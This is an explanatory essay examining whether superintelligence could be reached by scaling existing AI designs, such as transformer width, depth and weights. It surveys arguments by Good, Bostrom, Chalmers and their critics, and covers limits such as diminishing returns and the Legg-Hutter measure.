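# Can intelligence be raised above the human level by scaling the design of artificial systems?

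## What the claim says and which quantities it proposes to raise

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human being. One proposed way of building it is to take a kind of artificial intelligence that already works and make it larger, with more artificial neurons, more layers of them and more memory. Engineers call this scaling. The proposal combines three claims that people often accept or reject as a package:

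- The design claim: an artificial system can reach or pass human-level intelligence without reproducing the human mind's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts.
- The possibility claim: systems qualitatively more intelligent than any human are possible.
- The scaling claim: engineers can reach such systems by enlarging the architectural parameters of designs they already know how to build. An architectural parameter is a number that fixes the size or shape of a design, such as its number of layers.

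A person can hold the design claim and deny the possibility claim. They might expect a program quite unlike a brain to do everything people do, but also think that human reasoning is already universal, so that a person with enough time and paper could follow any argument a machine could produce. On that view, the only advantage a machine might have over people is speed.

One can also accept the possibility claim but doubt the scaling claim. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) endorses the answer "almost surely" to whether a machine could be superintelligent, but warns that growing an intelligent algorithm takes more than large amounts of computing power. On this account, how fast a system improves depends on both the effort put into improving it and how readily it responds to that effort. This casts doubt on relying on enlargement alone but doesn't refute it, since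 some designs may respond very well.

### Good and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first one to resemble a brain and probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess what principles later machines would use. His paper also contains an early version of the scaling claim. He wrote that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but that if engineers could build one, it seemed "fairly probable" that double the cost would buy ultraintelligence,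 though he gave no argument for the factor of two.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He left open how it would be built, so it could be a digital computer or cultured brain tissue. Most writers now use the definition from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an intellect that performs far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest".

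Bostrom (2009) took a moderate position on the design claim. *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, describes a range of approaches from "completely unnatural techniques" to the emulation of a particular brain, neuron by neuron. He thought that imitating biology was the surer route in the end, because the brain is the only system already known to have general intelligence, but that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well arrive sooner.

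### What would count as a qualitative difference

Bostrom's book defines three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any current system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The possibility claim concerns quality superintelligence.

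*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as one that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. It need not be better or faster at the things humans can do. Bostrom compares this to the gap between other animals and people. A chimpanzee could not understand a proof in geometry even with extra time or the help of other chimpanzees. This suggests a rough test, in which the machine's advantage is one of speed or numbers if people could do the task with more time or more workers, and one of quality if they still could not. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

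The distinction between speed and quality is easy to blur. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves suggest that a machine with ten gigabytes of storage could hold a copy of Wikipedia and so be "qualitatively superintelligent", because it would have direct access to all human knowledge. By the test above that is a difference of speed, since a person with an encyclopedia can look up the same facts slowly. The words "in practice" also make the test harder to apply, because a calculation that would take a person ten thousand years is out of human reach in practice, even though the person lacks only speed. Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a mind that was only fast might use its time to design a better one.

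*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, objects that he never gives a quantifiable definition of intelligence. The objection matters most for the scaling claim, because anyone who proposes to raise intelligence by raising another quantity needs to measure both. One candidate measure is the Legg-Hutter score, a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use the score to explain why intelligence forms a continuum with room above the human level, though they say they do not use it literally. In practice, researchers rely instead on particular tasks and on comparisons with people.

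Bostrom's 2009 essay poses a further difficulty for the scaling claim. He listed better architectures and learning algorithms as the "qualitative" advantages of machines, separate from processing power and memory capacity. By that definition, a larger machine of the same design gains no qualitative advantage. A defender of the scaling claim has to argue that the division is too sharp and that enough additional size produces new kinds of abilities.

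### Which humans the machine must beat

"Human level" can mean the level of an average person, of the best expert in each field, or of an organised group. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Good and Bostrom compared their machines with the most able individuals. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues use a group as the standard. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, they could match any machine by building a superintelligence and giving it the task.

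A system that equals the leading specialist in every field would be far above the average person. It would also be above every individual, because nobody has mastered every field, and Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Yet it might achieve nothing that a large university employing all those specialists could not. Whether the system exceeds the human level therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. For the possibility claim, the most informative comparison is with an organised group, because a problem that ten thousand experts fail to solve in a decade is about as close as anyone can get to one that humans cannot solve in practice.

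The breadth of a system's abilities matters as well. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not fully general, so a fully general machine would already be a superintelligence, with no further step needed.

### What a neural network is made of

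Most of the evidence about scaling concerns neural networks, which are programs built from simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function to produce one output number. A layer is a set of units that all take the same input, and the output of each layer becomes the input of the next.

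The weights start out roughly random. During training, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and computes the loss, a measure of the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the loss, a calculation called backpropagation, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation was biologically unrealistic, and that it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. Engineers have since used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, so his doubt about scaling was mistaken. If he was right that backpropagation is biologically unrealistic, that lends the design claim some support.

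Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. A series of layers then updates the lists, and the number of layers is the model's depth. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to each list, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that might come next.

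### Counting the weights

The two steps determine how many weights a layer needs. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) sets out the derivation. Write d for the width. In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's list by three square tables of weights, each d by d, to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and blends their values according to how well they match. A fourth d-by-d table maps the blend back onto the token's list. Attention therefore takes 4d² weights. The feed-forward step stretches the list to 4d numbers and shrinks it back to d, which takes two tables of 4d² weights each, or 8d² together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the resulting total for a model with L layers:

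weights ≈ 12 × L × d²

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers of width 12,288. The formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion weights.

Doubling the width raises the total to about 696 billion weights. The width sets both sides of every table, so the count grows with the square of the width. Doubling the depth gives only 348 billion, because it adds a second set of tables of the same size. Quadrupling the depth would therefore add as many weights as doubling the width. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a similar number of weights, the balance between width and depth made little difference to the loss within a wide range. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. This is one reason people usually describe a model's size by its number of weights alone.

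The formula omits the embedding table, which holds the starting list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-3 the table adds only about 0.6 billion weights, but in a model with two layers of width 128, one of the shapes that Kaplan and colleagues trained, it is about sixteen times as large as both layers together. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of their count, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 included it. A trend line drawn from small models can therefore depend on whether the table is counted.

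The factor of 12 is also specific to a particular generation of designs. In many newer models, several attention operations share one set of keys and values. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the number of attention weights in this case as 2(1 + 1/g)d², where g is the number of operations that share a set. When g is 8, attention takes 2.25d² weights instead of 4d².

The table applies the original formula to a model of GPT-3's shape and doubles one parameter at a time.

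| Architectural parameter | What it fixes | Value in GPT-3 | Weights after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Numbers that represent each token | 12,288 | 696 billion |
| Depth | Layers | 96 | 348 billion |
| Experts | Alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer | 1 | 290 billion |
| Context window | Tokens the model can take into account at once | 2,048 | 174 billion |
| Weights | Adjustable numbers in total | 174 billion | Follows from the other rows |

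In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few of them for each token. A GPT-3-shaped model with eight experts in each layer, two of them used at a time, would have about 986 billion weights and use about 290 billion of them to process any one token. Such a model therefore has two sizes, and the larger is a poor measure of the work it does per token.

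A longer context window adds almost no weights, but it does add computation because the attention step has more tokens to compare. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra computation equals the computation done with the weights when the window is twelve times the model's width, or about 147,000 tokens for a model as wide as GPT-3.

### Quantities that are not part of the design

Four other quantities can grow while the design stays the same. The first is training data, usually counted in tokens. The second is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at six operations per weight for each token of training text, or about a trillion per token for GPT-3. The third is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. The model uses roughly two operations per weight for each token, so inference compute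 rises when it writes long chains of reasoning or tries many solutions. The fourth is the number of copies of the model that an operator runs.

Many writers use "scaling" for all of these at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, multiplying the gains from better hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). None of the three is an architectural parameter. A laboratory can use the gains for a larger model, longer training, longer answers or more copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trend lasted ten years, operators could run more instances for each one they run today than there are people on Earth. They would count a collective of millions of instances as a single superintelligence if it performed well enough. Such a collective would show that collective superintelligence is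 possible, but it would not test the scaling claim. Their report treats scaling as one of four routes upwards from AGI, alongside new paradigms, collectives of many agents and systems that improve themselves.

The quantities also tend to rise together. Doubling a model's width quadruples its weights and the computation needed to train on each token, and developers usually train larger models on more data. When a new model outperforms its predecessor, any of these changes could be the cause. Attributing the improvement to the architecture requires an experiment that increases one quantity and holds the others fixed.

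## Philosophical arguments about minds above the human level

Before engineers had large networks to experiment on, philosophers were already debating whether artificial systems could exceed human intelligence. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) split Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

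### Chalmers's extension argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He adds the condition that no disaster or deliberate decision stops intelligent systems from creating others. He doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so AI+ is a modest version of what the possibility claim describes, and AI++ is a strong one.

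The second premise, which he calls the extension premise, covers the step past the human level. He supports it as follows:

1. If there is AI, people will produce it by an extendible method.
2. If they produce it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something intervenes.

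An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on step 1.

Some methods of creating intelligence are not obviously extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Similarly, making an accurate brain emulation more accurate only gives a closer copy of the same mind. Emulation might still help, since people could run emulated brains on faster hardware, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works, but in each case the extra intelligence would have to come from some further method.

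Machine learning is different because designers write a learning procedure and the system's abilities develop from it. If such a procedure produced a human-level system, Chalmers thinks people could probably soon improve the algorithm and extend the learning process. He says the same of artificial evolution and of programs written by hand. Unlike emulation, which aims to reproduce an existing brain, a learning procedure need not have a fixed target. This contrast is less clear for language models, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, for example, a model would have to know how the experiment turned out, whereas the scientists could observe the results before writing them down.

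The extension premise is broader than the scaling claim. Developers can extend a learning method by improving its algorithm, training for longer or enlarging the network, and only the last increases an architectural parameter. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Someone who agreed with him could accept his whole argument and still expect nothing from larger versions of existing designs.

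### Whether humans are at a limit

Chalmers mentions three ways to resist the premise. Humans might be as intelligent as any system can be. They might be at a local maximum, like a walker on a small hill who must go down before climbing a higher one. Or more intelligent systems might be possible, but the most intelligent systems humans can create might be exactly as intelligent as humans.

Against the first suggestion, he says it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound. In the Edge conversation *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he adds that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. The size of that space is weak evidence, since nearly all the other minds in it could be worse than ours. The point about evolution is stronger. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and it worked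 with brains that had to fit inside a skull and run on the energy in food. It would be a coincidence if the best brain under those constraints were also the best possible mind.

Chalmers thinks a local maximum is unlikely because intelligence can vary in so many ways. At a local maximum, every small change reduces intelligence, and this becomes less likely the more features there are to change. Designers can also make large jumps, which he calls "hill-leaping". The objection also assumes that the search begins from a mind like ours. If the design claim is true, a human-level machine might be built quite differently from a brain, so a local maximum that limited human brains need not limit the machine.

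The third suggestion has weaker support than the others, because people have already built machines that outperform them at particular tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, which its programmers could not have done. Chess is a narrow task, so the example doesn't settle the question for general intelligence.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. In a reply to his critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods for the later steps, but admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. The philosopher Prinz (2013) calls the reasoning problematic, but thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end before any of this happens. The conditions attached to the premises already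 allow for that possibility.

### Ten advantages of digital minds

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages a machine could have over a brain, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers similar material under four headings: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of human thinking.

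| Bostrom's advantage | Nearest item in Sotala's survey | Architectural parameter that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of computational elements | Serial processing power | None |
| Internal communication speed | No separate item | None directly, but it permits a larger system |
| Number of computational elements | Parallel processing power | Width, depth and number of weights |
| Storage capacity | Increased memory | Context window, or weights where they hold the knowledge |
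| Reliability, lifespan and sensors | Freedom from boredom and fatigue | None, apart from the number of inputs |
| Editability | Improvement of algorithms | None in itself, but designers can use it to change any of them |
| Duplicability | Copyability | None |
| Goal coordination | Perfect co-operation | None |
| Memory sharing | Transfer of skills | None |
| New modules, modalities and algorithms | New mental modules | None; it changes the kind of design |

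Only two of the ten advantages, the number of elements and storage capacity, directly change an architectural parameter. A machine with only the other eight could be far more capable than any human without being evidence for or against the scaling claim.

The number of elements fits the scaling claim best. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and the size of the skull and the body's energy supply limit how many more it could hold, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Bostrom argues that small changes in brain volume and wiring had large consequences when humans diverged from other apes, so the much larger changes possible in machines will probably have larger consequences still. But this argument combines volume with wiring, and it supports the scaling claim only if volume accounts for much of the effect. Econlib published an argument that, because intelligence varies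 with brain size among people, multiplying the number of neurons by ten would take a mind well past the smartest humans observed. This assumes that a relationship found within the narrow range of human brains continues far outside it.

Human working memory holds only about four or five chunks of information. A chunk is anything a person treats as a single item, such as a familiar word. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp at once relationships that people can only work through step by step. If he is right, more memory could lead to qualitatively better thinking. The closest parameter in a language model is the context window. GPT-3's window held far more than five chunks, but it was more like an open book than a set of ideas held in mind together. Sotala expects extra parallel processing to act like a larger working memory, by letting a mind follow more trains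 of thought and weigh more factors in a decision.

Designers can edit a digital mind, which makes it easier to experiment on than a living brain. They could, for example, add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex and see what happened. This weakens Chalmers's doubt about emulation, because an emulation that people can edit may be extendible even if a faithful copy is not.

Adding new modules would change a design rather than enlarge it. Recognising a face takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain has specialised machinery for vision. Geometry feels hard because the brain has no such machinery for it. Bostrom imagines a mind with equally specialised machinery for engineering or business strategy. Sotala describes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects.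 Just as people see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, a codic cortex would see two differently written programs for the same sequence of numbers as the same piece of code.

Sotala also gives evidence against relying on size alone. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. The contributions of hardware and algorithms may differ for other tasks.

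### Functions achieved by unlike means

The usual argument for the design claim is an analogy with flight. Aeroplanes have engines and rigid wings rather than flapping, feathered ones, and they fly faster and carry more than any bird. Similarly, a machine might think better than a brain without having the brain's architecture.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay by Yudkowsky, helps explain why such cases arise. Natural selection never gave animals steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads to them. Engineers can build with both. Sotala makes a related point about computing power. The brain's methods suit the constraints of biology, while designers of an artificial mind can use any algorithm that works. He cites estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for emulating a brain in detail. Other estimates for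 running a human-level mind are as low as 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴, though nobody knew the true requirement when he wrote.

The design claim doesn't require designers to understand human thinking. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued against Chalmers that people would need to understand their own psychology completely to design anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could take a quite different route from human intelligence. People would then need to understand the training process but not the resulting mind.

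The flight analogy is weak in several ways. Anyone can see whether a machine flies, but there is no equally simple test for intelligence. Aeroplanes and birds also depend on the same aerodynamics, and engineers knew which features of a wing produced lift and which they could leave out. No comparable theory separates the brain's essential features from its incidental ones. Aeroplanes also do not outdo birds at everything, since an airliner cannot land on a branch or find its own food.

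The analogy also fails to support the scaling claim. Doubling every dimension of an aeroplane makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. It must then fly faster to stay up, and if it is enlarged further, its structure eventually fails. Building large aircraft required new designs and materials as well as larger parts.

### Whether human understanding is already universal

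The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think but denies that intelligence can be raised above the human level, because he considers human understanding universal. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers. In his view, minds can still differ in speed and memory, but people can use computers to make up for both. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him as seeing "no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology", since there are already billions of humans.

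The reply in that list of criticisms is that speed, copying and shared goals would be transformative by themselves. This may be true, but making this reply concedes Deutsch's main point, because those advantages lead to speed or collective superintelligence without raising the quality of intelligence.

In a related objection, the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that machines of one computational class could never create machines of a higher class. Chalmers replied that intelligence depends on more than computational class. If humans are ordinary computing systems, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, yet their intelligence differs enormously. This reply works less well against Deutsch, who would say that mice are not explainers at all.

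Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could work through a language model's arithmetic by hand and produce its answer in a language they cannot read. Deutsch could reply that the person could learn the language. The dispute then depends on whether every explanation divides into parts small enough for a human mind to grasp and reassemble. If some do not, a machine with a larger memory could understand things that humans cannot, even with unlimited time and notes. Deutsch's premise that minds differ "only" in speed and memory would then be compatible with intelligence above the human level.

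### Whether intelligence depends on environment and culture

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for neural networks, made a different objection in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that intelligence develops together with a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for long. Children who grow up without human culture never acquire language. Most of humanity's problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in its books, tools and institutions.

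In his passage-by-passage reply to the essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky often asks why an argument against superhuman machines doesn't also rule out the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings as humans do, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Depending on an environment is therefore compatible with very large differences in ability.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have correspondingly exceptional power over the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was unimpressed, and interrupted his summary of this step with the names of von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, apparently as counterexamples. Yudkowsky answered more generally that all human brains share one basic design and nobody has had a brain a hundred times the normal size, so the range of intelligence among humans doesn't show where the upper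 limit lies. By the same reasoning, that range provides little evidence that a brain a hundred times larger would be much more intelligent.

On the role of civilisation, Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. The game suggests that the abilities of many minds don't simply add together, partly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of recorded chess, so he too was a product of the culture that Chollet describes.

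Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but says that doesn't mean it needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which surpassed human play after three days of practice against itself. A computer can generate practice games of Go very quickly. A system that had to learn medicine by running clinical trials would get results much more slowly, so Chollet's objection is stronger there.

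The objection that intelligence requires experience, a body or a culture is stronger against the claim that scaling will produce superhuman intelligence than against the claim that such intelligence is possible. Adding layers to a network gives it no new experience, so it may achieve little if experience is what the network lacks. Chalmers suggests that where bodies and culture are essential, designers can supply these through robots, communities of artificial systems or simulated surroundings. Superhuman machines would then remain possible, but building them would take more than enlarging the network.

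### Whether intelligence has a single dimension

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a similar view. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that any way of reducing this ability to one number would be arbitrary. A very capable system might therefore fail at some obvious tasks, and a high IQ test score would not show that a system has broad abilities.

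This objection is strongest when a machine is better than humans at some things and worse at others, because whether it is more intelligent overall then depends on how much each ability counts. The objection has no force if the machine is better at everything, since it would then rank higher however the abilities were weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring that a machine be better at everything.

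Chalmers's critics also raised the lack of an agreed measure of intelligence. In a hostile account of one of his talks, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, one critic complained that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers defined all three in his 2010 article, but he assumed that some measure can compare the intelligence of any two systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

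Chalmers also offers a version of his argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires two specific capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are better at creating systems with still more. H is a capacity that people care about, and a large enough increase in G must bring some increase in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning.

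To make this precise, let G(x) be the amount of G that system x has, and G′(x) the highest amount in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

- G′(x) > G(x) for the starting system, which here means humans.
- Among its successors, G′ rises at least in proportion to G.

If the first machine has δ times as much G as its makers, the nth-generation machine can have at least δⁿ times as much as those makers. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations.

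This version answers Kelly because it compares systems on one capacity at a time, but it makes the argument depend on correlations between capacities. A machine might become an extraordinary programmer and remain mediocre at diplomacy. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and leaves open how strong such correlations are. He notes that the link could be indirect, since a good enough programmer might create a separate system that was good at diplomacy.

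### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he questions whether intelligence could then keep growing fast enough to produce an explosion. Much of his case is based on good ideas becoming harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by using much more money and labour.

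Bottlenecks are another of his reasons. If only nine-tenths of a program can be sped up, the whole program can never run more than ten times as fast. Sotala gives the formula, known as Amdahl's law. When a fraction f of the work can be divided among n processors, the speed rises by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). With f = 0.9, a hundred processors give a factor of 9.2, and a million give slightly less than 10. Sotala adds that in practice people often use extra processors to solve larger problems in the same time, which increases the part of the work that can be divided. Such bottlenecks therefore limit speed more than the size of the problems a system can solve.

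Thorstad's main target is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work.

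Chalmers admits that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He imagines a first machine 10% more intelligent than its makers, a second 5% more intelligent than the first, and a third 2.5% more intelligent than the second. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point. That would be enough for AI+ but nowhere near enough for AI++.

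The same holds for Thorstad's case as a whole. He says that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten advances "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and the extension premise requires only advances of that size. His argument is mainly about how far and how fast progress can continue, and other writers sharply disagree with him about the speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

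Of Thorstad's reasons, the most relevant to the scaling claim is that performance rises more slowly than the resources used to achieve it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If that pattern held for intelligence, each equal step up would multiply the computing power required by the same factor. Engineers could still pass the human level if it were only a few steps away.

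### How the choice of measure changes the result

Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go uses Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of 10 to 1, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of 100 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every few years, the same improvement is therefore linear in Elo rating and exponential in the program's odds against a fixed opponent.

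Chalmers acknowledges that his argument has this weakness. If it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. Suppose four generations of machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800. Each generation is 100% better than the last, as the proportionality thesis requires. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the scores are about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, and the gains fall from 15% to 13% to 12%, so growth that looks explosive on the original scale no longer does.

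Chalmers proposes allowing only measures of intelligence that fit people's intuitive judgements. Thorstad uses such judgements to argue that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, intuition is a poor guide to systems far above the human level, since nobody has experience judging them.

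Other definitions change more than the scale, because they make intelligence depend on efficiency. Muehlhauser (2012) defines it as optimisation power, roughly the ability to achieve goals, divided by the resources used. If a model needs ten times the resources to double its optimisation power, it becomes only a fifth as intelligent. Chollet later defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" (quoted in *On a measure of intelligence*, 2024), meaning how efficiently a system learns something new. Skill at a particular task doesn't establish this efficiency, because extra training data can inflate the skill. By Chollet's definition, a larger model might outperform people on every familiar test and still be less intelligent than they are.

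Rescaling is less of a problem for the possibility claim, because taking a logarithm never changes which of two systems scores higher or how large a network must be to solve a given problem. A defender of the scaling claim can therefore skip the argument over whether growth is explosive and specify which tasks a larger system should be able to do and how much larger it would have to be.

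## Mathematical and physical limits on what a larger system can do

For some tasks, mathematicians can calculate how much larger a system must be to handle a harder version, or prove that enlarging it in a particular way will never be enough. Physics also limits the speed and size of any computer. Few of these results mention humans, so whether a limit matters for the possibility claim or the scaling claim depends on where it lies relative to human abilities.

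### The Legg-Hutter measure and its maximum

The Legg-Hutter score is precise enough to have a provable maximum. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far.
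- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Almost any game or task fits this description.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
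- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one environment of 10 bits counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits. This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer 10. Few people would choose 58, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and produces 58 next.

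Deep Blue gets a very low score, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation best. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average across all of them.

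Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need a way to find the shortest program that produces a given output. That would mean running all the shorter programs, but some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify every program that never stops. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes AIXI as only asymptotically computable, so real programs can approach it but never reach it. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in intelligence.

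The existence of a maximum doesn't show how close humans are to it. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would do in complex environments. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) was a preliminary attempt to turn the definition into a practical test, but any such test can only sample a finite number of environments.

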